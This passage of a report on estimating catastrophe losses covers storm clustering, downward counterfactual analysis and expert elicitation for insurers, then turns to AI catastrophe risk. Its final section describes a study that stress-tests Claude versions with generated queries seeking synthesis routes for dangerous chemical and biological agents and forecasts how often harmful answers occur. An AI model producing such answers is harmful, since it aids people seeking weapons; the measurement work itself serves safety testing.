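Priestley and colleagues used 918 simulated years from a climate model to measure how much clustering adds to losses. The model reproduced the jet stream and wave breaking seen in real clusters. Its winds over land were too weak, so they raised them by about 19%. They then estimated losses from the cube of how far the wind exceeded a local threshold, weighted by population.

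They divided each December–February season into 30 periods of three days, matching the 72 hours that reinsurers commonly use to define one event, and added up the losses for each season. They then shuffled the periods among all the seasons 10,000 times, which kept every storm but broke up the clusters of storms, and recalculated the totals.

The 200-year seasonal loss was 10–20% higher in the original seasons than in the shuffled ones. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two losses is 1.0 to 1.3, so the simulations barely rule out no effect. At return periods below about three years, losses were lower in the original seasons because their quiet winters were quieter than those in the shuffled seasons.

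The largest three-day loss typically made up 25–50% of the seasonal total at both short and long return periods. This helps explain why the increase is modest compared with the effect of clustering on the number of storms.

Climate models may also underestimate clustering. Cusack points out that the model used by Karremann and colleagues does not reproduce the stronger clustering of severe storms found in the long historical records. Priestley and colleagues used a different model with finer resolution. Its pattern of clustering resembled the observed one, but the strength differed in places. The 36 years of observations are too few to test the modelled clustering at a return period of 200 years.

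### Busy winters with stronger storms

The negative binomial model changes only the number of storms. If busy winters also bring stronger storms, yearly losses vary even more. With N storms in a year and an average loss of Y per storm, the expected total is

E(total) = E(N) × E(Y) + cov(N, Y).

The covariance is positive if N and Y tend to be high in the same years. A positive covariance raises the average total, and usually raises the extreme totals by more.

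Hunter and colleagues looked for this dependence in storms from 1950 to 2003, measuring intensity by how strongly the air rotated. The number of storms in a winter and their average intensity had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.6 across much of northern Europe, and about 0.47 near Gothenburg. The correlation remained when the researchers compared changes from one winter to the next, so long-term trends do not explain it.

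The pressure patterns accounted for about two-thirds of the correlation at Gothenburg. When pressure over Scandinavia is low, the winds steer more storms toward northern Europe and make it easier for them to strengthen. Near Barcelona the correlation was slightly negative, so a model should not apply the same adjustment to all of Europe.

A model that treated number and intensity as independent underestimated the variance of the winter total by 10–50% over the storm tracks. To examine rarer winters, Hunter and colleagues used Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any variable can exceed its mean by k standard deviations:

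P(total ≥ mean + k standard deviations) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

For a 200-year level, k is about 14. Including the dependence raised this upper bound by 13% at Gothenburg and lowered it by 5% at Barcelona. Both percentages are changes in a very loose bound, not in the estimated 200-year level. The bound is also on total storm intensity, not insured loss, which rises much more steeply with wind speed.

An insurer should not add this 13% to the 10–20% found by Priestley and colleagues. Their shuffling broke both the grouping of storms and the link between the number of storms and their intensity, so their figure already includes both effects.

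### A model fitted to the 1990 season

The 1990 season shows how strongly the assumption of independence can affect a tail estimate. Khare and colleagues ranked the storms within each year by severity and estimated how often the fourth most severe would be as severe as Wiebke in 1990. Their model with independent storms gave a return period of well over 5,000 years. A version that clustered only the most severe storms, about a fifth of the total, gave 500 to 1,000 years.

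These figures are much longer than Karremann and colleagues' 40 to 65 years because Khare and colleagues used a stricter criterion. They required all four of the year's largest storms across four countries to be at least as severe as Wiebke, whereas Karremann and colleagues counted German storms above fixed levels. Even under the clustered model, a 39-year record had only a 4–8% chance of containing such a year. The comparison also somewhat favors clustering, because 1990 was among the data used to calibrate the model and was known to be exceptional before the calculation.

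Khare and colleagues then applied both models to a reinsurance contract that covers the part of each storm's loss between two limits. If the contract renewed its cover after every storm, clustering made the yearly payment more variable but left its average unchanged. If the contract paid its full limit only once a year, clustering lowered the average payment, because more of the storms struck after the cover had run out and the insurer had to bear those losses itself.

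### Hurricanes and earthquakes

Hurricanes also cluster, partly because El Niño and sea temperatures can raise or lower the rate for a whole season. Four hurricanes damaged Florida within about six weeks in 2004. A yearly factor like the one for windstorms can represent this, but earthquakes require a different model, because one earthquake can trigger others nearby. Raschke describes an earthquake cluster as a large main shock with smaller shocks before or after it, related in time and place. In New Zealand, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck west of Christchurch in September 2010, and a smaller one beneath the city killed 185 people five months later. A model has to generate aftershocks around each simulated main shock and allow them to continue into later years, because raising the earthquake rate across the country for a year would not reproduce that sequence.

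## Near misses reimagined as disasters

Loss records mostly leave out events that came close to causing a disaster. In downward counterfactual analysis, analysts try to recover that evidence by taking a real event and asking how small changes could have made it worse. The term comes from psychology, where an upward counterfactual is a thought about how the past could have gone better. Gordon Woo of the model vendor RMS brought it into risk analysis. Woo cites a psychologist's finding that nine in ten counterfactual thoughts are upward, which may help explain why analysts rarely look for ways events could have been worse.

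### Making an event worse in steps

*Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) describes the search as a group exercise. The group starts with a notable event, and one person suggests a change that would have raised the loss by about 10%. The others take turns adding to the loss until nobody can think of another plausible way to increase it. They can change the event's timing, location or energy release, or the decisions people made.

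Woo's main example is a great earthquake off Sumatra, Indonesia, in 1833, whose tsunami mostly spread into the open ocean. In 1999 researchers used coral growth to revise its magnitude to between 8.8 and 9.2. Woo argues that an analyst could then have reached the disaster of December 2004 in five steps:

1. Assume that the magnitude was 9.2.
2. Let the rupture extend further northwest, where a magnitude 8.5 earthquake struck in 1861.
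3. Move it about 1,000 km northwest along the same plate boundary.
4. Follow the tsunami from there to India, Sri Lanka and Thailand.
5. Note that the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system.

The 2004 tsunami killed about 230,000 people. Woo wrote these steps knowing they had to end in that disaster, and moving a rupture 1,000 km is a large change. The move was defensible, though, because a hazard model published three months before the disaster already allowed a magnitude 9.2 earthquake anywhere along that boundary. The model covered only shaking, so the search would have added the tsunami, but not its probability. Evidence for the probability came later from deposits in a cave in northern Sumatra, which record a tsunami about every 450 years on average.

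Reimagining a past event with different human decisions can reveal risks that a model of the hazard alone would miss. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2016), Woo compares two years of similar rainfall in Thailand. In 1995 two dams stored much of the runoff. In 2011 the authorities had kept the reservoirs high and had to release large amounts of water during the floods. Insured losses approached $15 billion. An analyst who had reimagined 1995 with full reservoirs could have found this possibility before 2011.

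### Rules for acceptable changes

An open-ended search can quickly exceed the available computing power. Lin, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*, therefore added rules for which changes to allow and when to stop:

1. Choose a past event and describe or model its consequences.
2. Define acceptable changes. The strictest rule allows only changes that leave the event at least as probable as before.
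3. Set a stopping point, such as a number of deaths or the breach of a building standard.
4. Change a feature of the event.
5. Keep the change if it makes the consequences worse. Otherwise, try another.
6. Stop if the event has reached the stopping point, or return to step 4.

They list ten kinds of change: location, timing, energy release, cascading events, coinciding events, human error, human decisions, social and political conditions, the environment, and exposure.

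Removing a second hazard can also make an event worse. Typhoon Yunya crossed the Philippines during the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and some ash reached Singapore, 2,400 km away. Lin and colleagues simulated the eruption using the weather from several days earlier, before the typhoon. In this simulation, the ash concentration at Singapore's airport rose to more than five times the modern no-fly limit. Starting the eruption another six hours earlier raised the peak by over 25%. These few runs show that such an outcome was possible, but estimating its probability would require simulating many more start times.

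The rule that a storm's probability may change by no more than one percentage point can also be too weak. In 2001 Tropical Cyclone Vamei reached latitude 1.4°N, just north of Singapore. Lin and colleagues moved it to 1.35°N and accepted the change because the probabilities of a storm that close to the equator differed by less than one percentage point. Both probabilities were below one in 10,000, so the change would have passed however much rarer the shifted storm was. A ratio of the two probabilities would be a better test.

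### A building collapse at a busier hour

On March 15, 1986, the six-story Hotel New World in Singapore collapsed at 11:25 a.m., killing 33 of the 50 people trapped inside. The building had stood for 15 years, even though its original design had not allowed for its own weight. Lin and colleagues therefore treated the hour of the collapse as random.

They estimated how many people were inside at each hour from reports of missing people and typical patterns of building use. A restaurant and nightclub brought the number to about 300 between 7 p.m. and midnight. They put the chance of a collapse at a busier time at 25%, and up to about 300 people could have died in one. If two-thirds of those inside had died, as in the real collapse, the toll would have been about 200.

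The 25% depends on a collapse being equally likely at every hour. An extra 250 people weigh perhaps 17 tonnes, and a weak building may be more likely to fail when it is full. If so, the chance of a collapse during busy hours was higher than 25%.

An insurer would also need the yearly rate of such collapses. If Singapore had one in 70 years, multiplying that rate by 25% gives a return period of 280 years for a collapse at a busy hour. With only one collapse, the 95% range is about 50 to 11,000 years, even if the 25% is exactly right. Singapore also tightened its building rules in 1989, which should have lowered the rate.

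### Past events in the Lloyd's and RMS study

Lloyd's, in *Reimagining history* (2017), applied the idea to many kinds of insured loss. The London insurance market produced the study with RMS, and Woo was one of its authors. These are some of its examples:

| Event | Actual outcome | Worse version | Chance given in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm, July 2012 | Missed the Earth | Storm hits the Earth, costing the US $0.6–2.6 trillion | About 4% |
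| Boston storm surge, February 2013 | Arrived at low tide | Arrives at high tide, causing a 100-year flood | About 17% |
| Hurricane Matthew, 2016 | About $3 billion in US insured losses | Category 4 landfall at Palm Beach, up to $30 billion | None |
| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | $35–55 billion in expected claims | Category 4 strike on Miami, $150 billion | None |
| Air Canada flight 759, July 2017 | No collision | Collision with planes on the ground, involving over 500 passengers | None |

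The first two probabilities have a clear basis, because the sun's rotation and the tides follow regular cycles and the storms could have arrived at any point in them.

The aircraft case is harder to quantify. On its approach to San Francisco airport, the plane lined up with a taxiway where four full planes were waiting. Air traffic control ordered the pilot to abort the landing when the plane was 30 meters above the ground. A reconstruction showed that pulling up five seconds later would have caused a collision. To estimate the probability of such a collision, an analyst would also need to know how often crews line up with a taxiway and how often someone notices too late.

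Lloyd's suggested that insurers keep an alternative claims book, listing what near misses would have cost them. They could use it to check catastrophe models and to add to the disaster scenarios that Lloyd's already requires its syndicates to test. Where no model exists, the study recommends simulating many combinations of conditions, such as rainfall and tides, and calculating the losses under the insurer's contracts. The results could inform prices, limits on exposure and capital. Lloyd's also expected company boards to find a variation on a real event more convincing than an abstract scenario. The study does not report how much these methods changed any insurer's 250-year loss.

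### Hurricane Ivan and New Orleans

In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan, a Category 4 storm, moved slowly toward New Orleans before turning and striking Alabama. At one stage, forecasters gave it a 25% chance of hitting New Orleans as an extreme storm. Lloyd's describes how to build an event tree from that point, with branches for the hurricane's track, its category at landfall, the height of its storm surge and inland flooding.

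A modeler would give each branch a probability and multiply along each path. If the chance of a strike was 25% and the surge would then have had, say, a 40% chance of breaching the levees, the chance of a catastrophic flood was 10%. Hurricane Katrina caused such a flood the following August. Woo points out that no one could have foreseen Katrina's losses by resampling the hurricane wind speeds recorded before 2005. An event tree can include the strength of the levees, which wind data don't measure.

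The 25% was the forecast at one stage, and choosing the most alarming stage exaggerates the risk. Suppose that 100 hurricanes each start with a 1% chance of hitting a city. On average, one will hit it. If the forecasts are accurate, adding up the probabilities three days after each storm formed also gives an average of one. Adding up each storm's highest forecast probability could give an average as high as 5.6. An insurer should therefore use the forecast from the same stage of every storm, including storms that never seemed threatening.

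### Near misses as reassurance

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers can see near misses as successes rather than warnings, and feel safer afterward.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports experiments with hypothetical choices in which only some participants learned of earlier near misses. In the first experiment, those participants were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they came from the general public or had a particular interest in risk and disasters. In the second, participants said whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and the stated probability of damage varied. Near-miss information again made people less willing to protect themselves.

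Some reassurance after a near miss can be reasonable, since a house that survives a storm may be sturdier than its owner thought. That explanation is weaker for the second experiment, because the participants already had a probability of damage.

In experiments using scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier choices, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged protective choices. Downward counterfactuals encourage the second interpretation, so they may make people more cautious. These experiments do not test whether they also make probability estimates more accurate.

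### From reimagined losses to probabilities

Woo proposes giving each historical event a table of possible losses with their probabilities. One way to combine the tables is to calculate the yearly rate of losses above a level L as

rate(L) = (1/N) × Σ P_j(L)

where N is the number of years of record and P_j(L) is the chance that event j would have caused a loss above L. An ordinary loss record sets each P_j to either zero or one.

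The appendix to the Lloyd's study extends this to precursors, such as volcanic unrest or terrorist plots. It multiplies the frequency of each precursor by the chance that it develops into a damaging event, then by the chance that the event causes a loss above L, and adds up the results. The method suits hazards with many incidents and few losses, which so far include AI.

Woo applied the first part of this calculation to the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, in the Caribbean. Before it erupted in 1995, a standard catalog listed only one eruption, in 1630, which suggests a rate of about 0.3% a year. But the volcano had also gone through three periods of unrest in the previous century. Woo put the eruption rate at about 1% a year, which implies that about one period of unrest in three would lead to an eruption.

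Precursors can narrow an estimate considerably. Suppose that five hurricanes threatened a city in 50 years and none hit it. The lack of hits alone rules out only yearly hit probabilities above 5.8%. If each threat had a 10% chance of becoming a hit, the estimated rate is 1% a year, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 2.3%. But this range leaves out any uncertainty about the 10%, and the whole range would double if the true chance were 20%.

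The calculation must also allow for better outcomes. Suppose ten storms each had a 20% chance of hitting a city and two did. The expected number of hits is two. Counting the two real hits as certain and adding 0.2 for each of the eight misses gives 3.6, which is 80% too high. An analyst who searches only for worse outcomes and adds the results to the loss record makes this error. Reruns of weather forecasts avoid it because they include milder versions of each season as well as worse ones.

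A long chain of changes can be very unlikely even when each step seems plausible. If five independent steps each have a 30% chance, the chance of all five is 0.24%.

### The choice of starting events

A search can start only from known events. Woo acknowledges that without knowledge of the 1833 earthquake, this method would have given no warning of the 2004 tsunami. Known events tend to be those that caused damage or attracted research. Lin and colleagues, for example, chose the Hotel New World because it was prominent in disaster databases. No general catalog of near misses exists for natural hazards, so an analyst cannot tell how many similar events are missing.

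Woo answers that each historical event acts as a "radar detector" for others, and that a longer catalog with larger events covers more of the possibilities. This should help find missing scenarios, but it does not remove the bias in their probabilities. A thousand variations on Hurricane Ivan still come from one storm, so weighting each as an independent event would make hurricanes like Ivan seem too common.

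Woo also argues that the method reduces overfitting, because it keeps analysts from relying on the exact details of a few past disasters. That is plausible, but most of the supporting examples start from a known disaster and work backward to an earlier event that resembled it. A fair test would record the scenarios in advance and count how many did and did not happen.

The collapse of two dams above the Libyan city of Derna in September 2023 is stronger evidence, because the warning came before it. Woo (2024) reports in *Downward counterfactual search for cascading losses* that a Libyan hydrologist pointed out in 2022 that a storm in 1959 would have destroyed the dams if they had existed then. The analysis added only the dams to a real storm, so it did not need a probability for an imagined one. Rain heavy enough to destroy the dams had already fallen once in the previous 63 years.

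## Expert judgment

Estimating a probability from a near miss requires judgments that no record can supply, such as the chance that a levee would have failed. Every catastrophe model contains similar judgments. Modelers ask experts how to weight competing models, how large an earthquake can get, and what value to give a parameter that the data don't determine. For example, experts set the weights on the many versions of the California earthquake model.

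### A logic tree with two branches

Modelers often organize these judgments in a logic tree. Each fork is a choice that the evidence does not settle, and each branch has a weight that expresses how far the experts trust it. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the idea with two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the first model gives a $1 billion loss a yearly probability of 0.2% (a 500-year return period) and the second gives it 1% (100 years). The weighted average is

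0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.52%,

or once in 192 years. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average would be 0.36%, or once in 278 years. A modest change of opinion thus moves the loss from one side of the 250-year level to the other.

Branches can fork again. If the first model, with its weight of 0.6, needs a maximum magnitude, and the experts give one candidate value a weight of 0.5, the complete branch has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An unlikely but pessimistic branch can account for most of the average. A branch with a weight of 0.05 and a 5% yearly probability of exceeding a given loss contributes 0.25% to the average, more than half of the 0.4% that defines a 250-year loss.

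Analysts can update the weights with Bayes's rule as observations arrive, although Zanetti notes that they rarely do. In the example, 50 years without a $1 billion loss would raise the first model's weight only from 0.6 to 0.69, so the answer would still depend heavily on the experts' original opinion.

### Measured overconfidence

In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tested experts for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to forecast losses of an aircraft it had never flown. The experts gave 90% intervals for 14 quantities whose true values the researchers could check. Accurate intervals would have contained about 13 of the 14 values. The median expert's intervals contained five, or 36%. If the questions were independent, an expert with accurate intervals would do that badly about once in a million tests.

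Only nine experts remained in this analysis because 11 others had looked up or already knew at least one answer. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, also found widespread errors among 320 experts from 33 studies on subjects from volcanoes to public health. Only 87 (27%) gave ranges that passed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

Reputation does not identify the experts who perform well. Hemming and colleagues found no link between experts' performance and their experience or self-rated expertise, though the sample was small. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance.

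### Gains from grouping and discussion

Hemming and colleagues also averaged the nine experts' distributions with equal weights. The group's 90% intervals contained 13 of the 14 true values, more than any individual's. They were about twice as wide as a typical expert's, because the average included the disagreement between experts as well as each expert's uncertainty.

The experts then discussed the questions and privately revised their answers. Eight of the nine improved, typically capturing two or three more true values, but six still failed the 5% test. Discussion hardly changed the group average, which already had nearly the right coverage. In this case, averaging several people's answers helped more than discussion did.

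The method of averaging also matters. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval of 5 to 6, which lies outside both experts' ranges. Averaging the probability distributions gives an interval of about 0 to 11, which covers both opinions. Averaging percentiles failed the 5% test in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

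### Cooke's Classical Model

Equal weights treat the best and worst experts alike. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed an alternative in 1988, now known as the Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Most studies have used about ten questions, while Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend at least 15.
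2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question and for the target questions that the study is meant to answer. These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The analyst finds the share s of true answers that fell in each interval and calculates 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of calibration questions. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
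4. The analyst calculates an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. For a proportion, a range of 0.05 to 0.10 is more informative than one of 0.03 to 0.90.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their products.
6. The analyst averages the experts' distributions with these weights, and chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the highest product of accuracy and information.

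On ten questions, an expert gets the highest possible accuracy score, 0.83, when one true answer falls in each outer interval and four fall in each inner one. With three in each outer interval and two in each inner one, the score is about 0.002. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of only about three, so accuracy mostly determines the weights, and experts cannot make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges.

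Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, and their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion. Two experts passed the cutoff, with combined scores of 0.124 and 0.068. Dividing each score by their sum gave weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other seven experts got zero weight. The weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight average. The two methods gave similar median estimates, but the equal-weight intervals were 34% wider on average.

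### Tests of performance weights

That comparison favors the Classical Model, because it used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them. Cross-validation is fairer because it sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and tests them on the rest. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 516 experts in 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies.

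A weighting wins if its product of accuracy and information is higher. Equal weights were slightly more accurate in the larger collection, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights, but performance weights won because they gave narrower ranges. An insurer that fears underestimating its 250-year loss more than holding too much capital might reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke developed the method and took part in both comparisons, and the larger collection includes the earlier 33 studies.

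Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts did not differ in skill. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least across the questions in one study.

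### The SSHAC procedure

Seismologists mostly use a procedure that the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out in 1997. It has a different goal, which is to represent the center, body and range of credible views in the informed technical community, as the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI (2015), explains.

Zanetti describes a process in which some experts propose models, a panel evaluates them, and an integrator turns the panel's judgments into weights for a logic tree. The experts have to agree that the final distribution represents the views of their group or the wider scientific community, but they need not agree on which model is right.

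The Classical Model can do badly at representing the views of a whole expert community. In 13 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the more common version of performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert. But a whole community can be overconfident, and representing its views faithfully would preserve the error. Calibration questions can reveal overconfidence, though the SSHAC procedure does not use them to set its weights.

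### The Swiss PEGASOS study

In the PEGASOS project, Swiss nuclear operators applied Level 4, the most elaborate form of the procedure, to four power plant sites from 2000 to 2004. The estimates ranged very widely, and Klügel (2005) wrote in *Expert Judgement Methods* that the project "failed to provide results meaningful for decision making". In Klügel's calculations for the Gösgen plant, the probability distribution for the frequency of a large, early radioactive release was almost flat. Klügel argued that experts could have saved much of the work by naming an upper and a lower limit and treating everything between them as equally likely. Klügel preferred Cooke's principles, which require experts' probabilities to be testable against observations, at least in principle.

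Klügel worked for the Gösgen plant and so had an interest in the outcome. A flat distribution can also be the right answer when the evidence is poor. The regulator, ENSI, found the results usable. On its *PEGASOS* page, it describes its assessment as mainly positive and reports that it took measures to improve the plants' earthquake safety. It also suggested refinements to reduce the "substantial spread" of the results.

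The operators paid for a revision, which 25 experts worked on from 2008 to 2013. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the revision narrowed the range of estimates for rapid shaking with a yearly probability between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The 95th percentile was nearly six times the 5th in the original study and about three times the 5th in the revision. Ground-motion models better suited to Swiss conditions helped narrow the range, but new soil measurements increased the uncertainty about how the sites would respond, because different techniques gave inconsistent results.

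Most of the remaining uncertainty was within each expert's own assessment rather than in differences between experts. Renault and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts had considered the wider community's views.

In 2015 the regulator, ENSI, rejected the revised hazard results despite their narrower range. It accepted the models of ground motion and soil but found the part on earthquake sources deficient. A reply from swissnuclear (2015), which had managed the project for the operators, lists six criticisms. Two concern how the project elicited expert judgments of maximum magnitudes and earthquake rates, which the short Swiss record cannot settle. ENSI replaced the rejected results with hazard figures from a "hybrid model" and required the plants to prove in three stages, by the end of 2020, that they could withstand an extremely unlikely earthquake.

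### Are weights on models probabilities?

A logic tree uses its weights as probabilities, however the experts chose them. Zanetti disputes this using the Italian seismic hazard model MPS19, which combines eleven models of earthquake rates. The MPS19 team gave each model one weight for its performance against data and another from expert judgment, multiplied the two, and scaled the products to sum to one. The models' estimates for magnitude 4.5 earthquakes in the Italian region range from about 3 to 17 a year, with a weighted average of 5.7. The two models that the experts rated highest give 4.75 and 6.1.

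Zanetti argues that experts who lack the evidence for a precise earthquake rate also lack the evidence for precise weights. Experts often express their confidence in words, and turning those words into numbers is partly arbitrary. Averaging can also hide a split in opinion. A panel might be confident that the rate is close to either 4.75 or 6.1 but doubt that it is 5.4.

Zanetti would instead ask the experts to rank ranges of rates by how confident they are in each, with separate ranges around 4.75 and 6.1. A decision maker would then consider a wider set of rates when more is at stake.

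Probability weights are practical because they produce the single average that engineers use to compare expected losses. Insurers also need such a number to set prices, and a ranking by confidence does not provide one without a further decision rule. But weights that add up to one can be read as each model's probability of being right only if exactly one model is right, and all eleven could be wrong.

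An insurer can use the average to set prices and still look at the branches separately when setting capital. In the two-branch example, the average return period for the $1 billion loss is 192 years, which hides the experts' disagreement over whether it is 100 or 500 years.

### From known answers to 250-year events

Observation can eventually settle the Italian disagreement. At 5.7 earthquakes a year, about 170 would occur in 30 years, enough to distinguish a rate of 4.75 a year from one of 6.1 if the earthquakes were independent. Thirty years is too short to check experts' estimates of 250-year events this way, so using the Classical Model requires assuming that experts who do well on calibration questions also estimate these rare events well.

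That assumption is almost untested. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers eventually observed the answers to the target questions in only two of 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones. Cross-validation shows that skill on some calibration questions carries over to others, which is weaker evidence than a test on the target questions.

Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill to carry over between different kinds of task. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. Estimating a portfolio's 250-year loss requires both kinds of judgment, because one storm can damage many places. Hanea and Nane advise asking calibration questions in the same format as the target questions, ideally about measurements from the same field that will soon become available.

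The scores also contain little information about the far tail. Ten accurate 90% intervals should miss about one true answer, and the accuracy score is the same whether the miss is narrow or enormous. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, describes the information score as insensitive to tails.

A convention determines the shape of the distribution beyond the 95th percentile. The standard software takes the range of all the experts' answers, extends it by 10% at each end, and spreads the last 5% of probability evenly between the expert's 95th percentile and the new upper limit. Suppose the experts' answers for an insurer's yearly loss run from zero to $100 million, and $100 million is one expert's 95th percentile. That expert's distribution ends at $110 million and has a 250-year loss of about $109 million, whatever the expert believes about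 rarer losses.

An analyst can avoid this by asking experts for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their uncertainty about the 250-year loss itself. The calibration questions would ask for other 250-year levels. For example, the analyst could show experts 40 years of measurements from rivers where documents and sediments record floods over a thousand years or more, and ask for the 250-year flood. The longer records would give only approximate answers, and some experts might recognize the rivers. A good score would be evidence of skill at extrapolating floods, but the insurer would still have to assume that the same experts could judge hurricane losses.

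## Which methods could apply to AI catastrophe risk

Insurers already have some data on AI-related losses, such as those from lawsuits over alleged harms and from cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. These losses happen often enough for insurers to start estimating their average yearly cost with their usual methods.

There is no record of catastrophic AI losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives four examples of what they might involve: disrupted transport systems, a power grid failure, a pathogen designed by AI, and unauthorized control of advanced weapons. A curve fitted to lawsuits and online theft would provide little information about such events, just as common storms at Maiquetía provided little information about the rare kind that caused the disaster.

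### Four years without a catastrophe

ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass audience in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above 53% at 95% confidence, using the same zero-event calculation applied earlier to 50-year records.

Even this weak bound holds only if the risk has stayed the same, and the systems in use today are very different from those of 2022. If the rate of catastrophes had doubled every year, the same four years without a catastrophe would allow a 96% chance of at least one in the fifth year.

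Counting simultaneous copies of an AI model as separate observations adds little to the record, because the copies share the same training and flaws. They are like rain gauges under a single storm. If every pair of copies had a correlation of 0.5, a million copies would give an estimate of an average only about as precise as one from two independent copies.

### Methods that depend on a natural record

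Slip budgets have no evident counterpart in AI. Researchers can measure how fast computing power and model abilities grow, but no law requires that growth to cause a certain amount of damage, whereas plate motion must end in earthquakes or creep.

Sediment records have no evident counterpart for AI either, because the relevant systems have existed for only a few years. Computer logs can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time, but they cannot extend the record to before the systems existed.

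Physical limits add little beyond the policy limits that already cap an insurer's losses.

Modelers can't simulate AI disasters the way they simulate storms, because nobody has equations linking an AI model's abilities to a disaster. The other parts of a catastrophe model transfer more easily. An insurer can find out which of its customers depend on the same cloud provider or AI model, and estimate what each would lose if that service failed for a week.

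### Borrowing from cyber losses and software failures

An insurer could make up for some of the missing data by pooling records of AI failures with those of cyberattacks and software outages that spread in similar ways, as hydrologists pool records from different gauges.

Records of events with other causes are more promising for estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe than its frequency. A week without electricity costs a factory about the same whether an AI system, a human hacker or a faulty update caused it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) similarly argue that AI catastrophes would involve kinds of damage that insurers already have to consider in other scenarios. But records of human hacking do not show how often an AI system would cause a blackout.

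There is no record of AI catastrophes to test against the other records in a group, so the choice of group would rest on judgment. That choice matters a lot, because the cyber studies discussed earlier disagree even about whether the average loss is finite.

Cyber data also have gaps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The data also go out of date quickly. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but increasingly it only steals them.

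### Extreme value methods for rare model outputs

AI developers face a problem much like the insurer's. They may test a language model with a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions, so a harmful response too rare to appear in the test can still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict such responses.

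An AI model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response shows the behavior of concern. A query that the model almost always refuses might have a p of one in a million. The developer can extrapolate from measured values of p even when the test produces no harmful response.

The method converts each p into a score:

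ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, which makes the logarithm of the share of queries above a score a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the expected highest score by the same amount.

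Suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between those two points, ln p goes from −13.8 to −9.2, so it shrinks by a third. A line through them shrinks it by another third at each further step:

| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
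| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of the AI model Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They measured the probability that each of four other versions of Claude would respond to a query with one particular harmful answer. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

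The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Predictions for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within that range 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of predictions outside the factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

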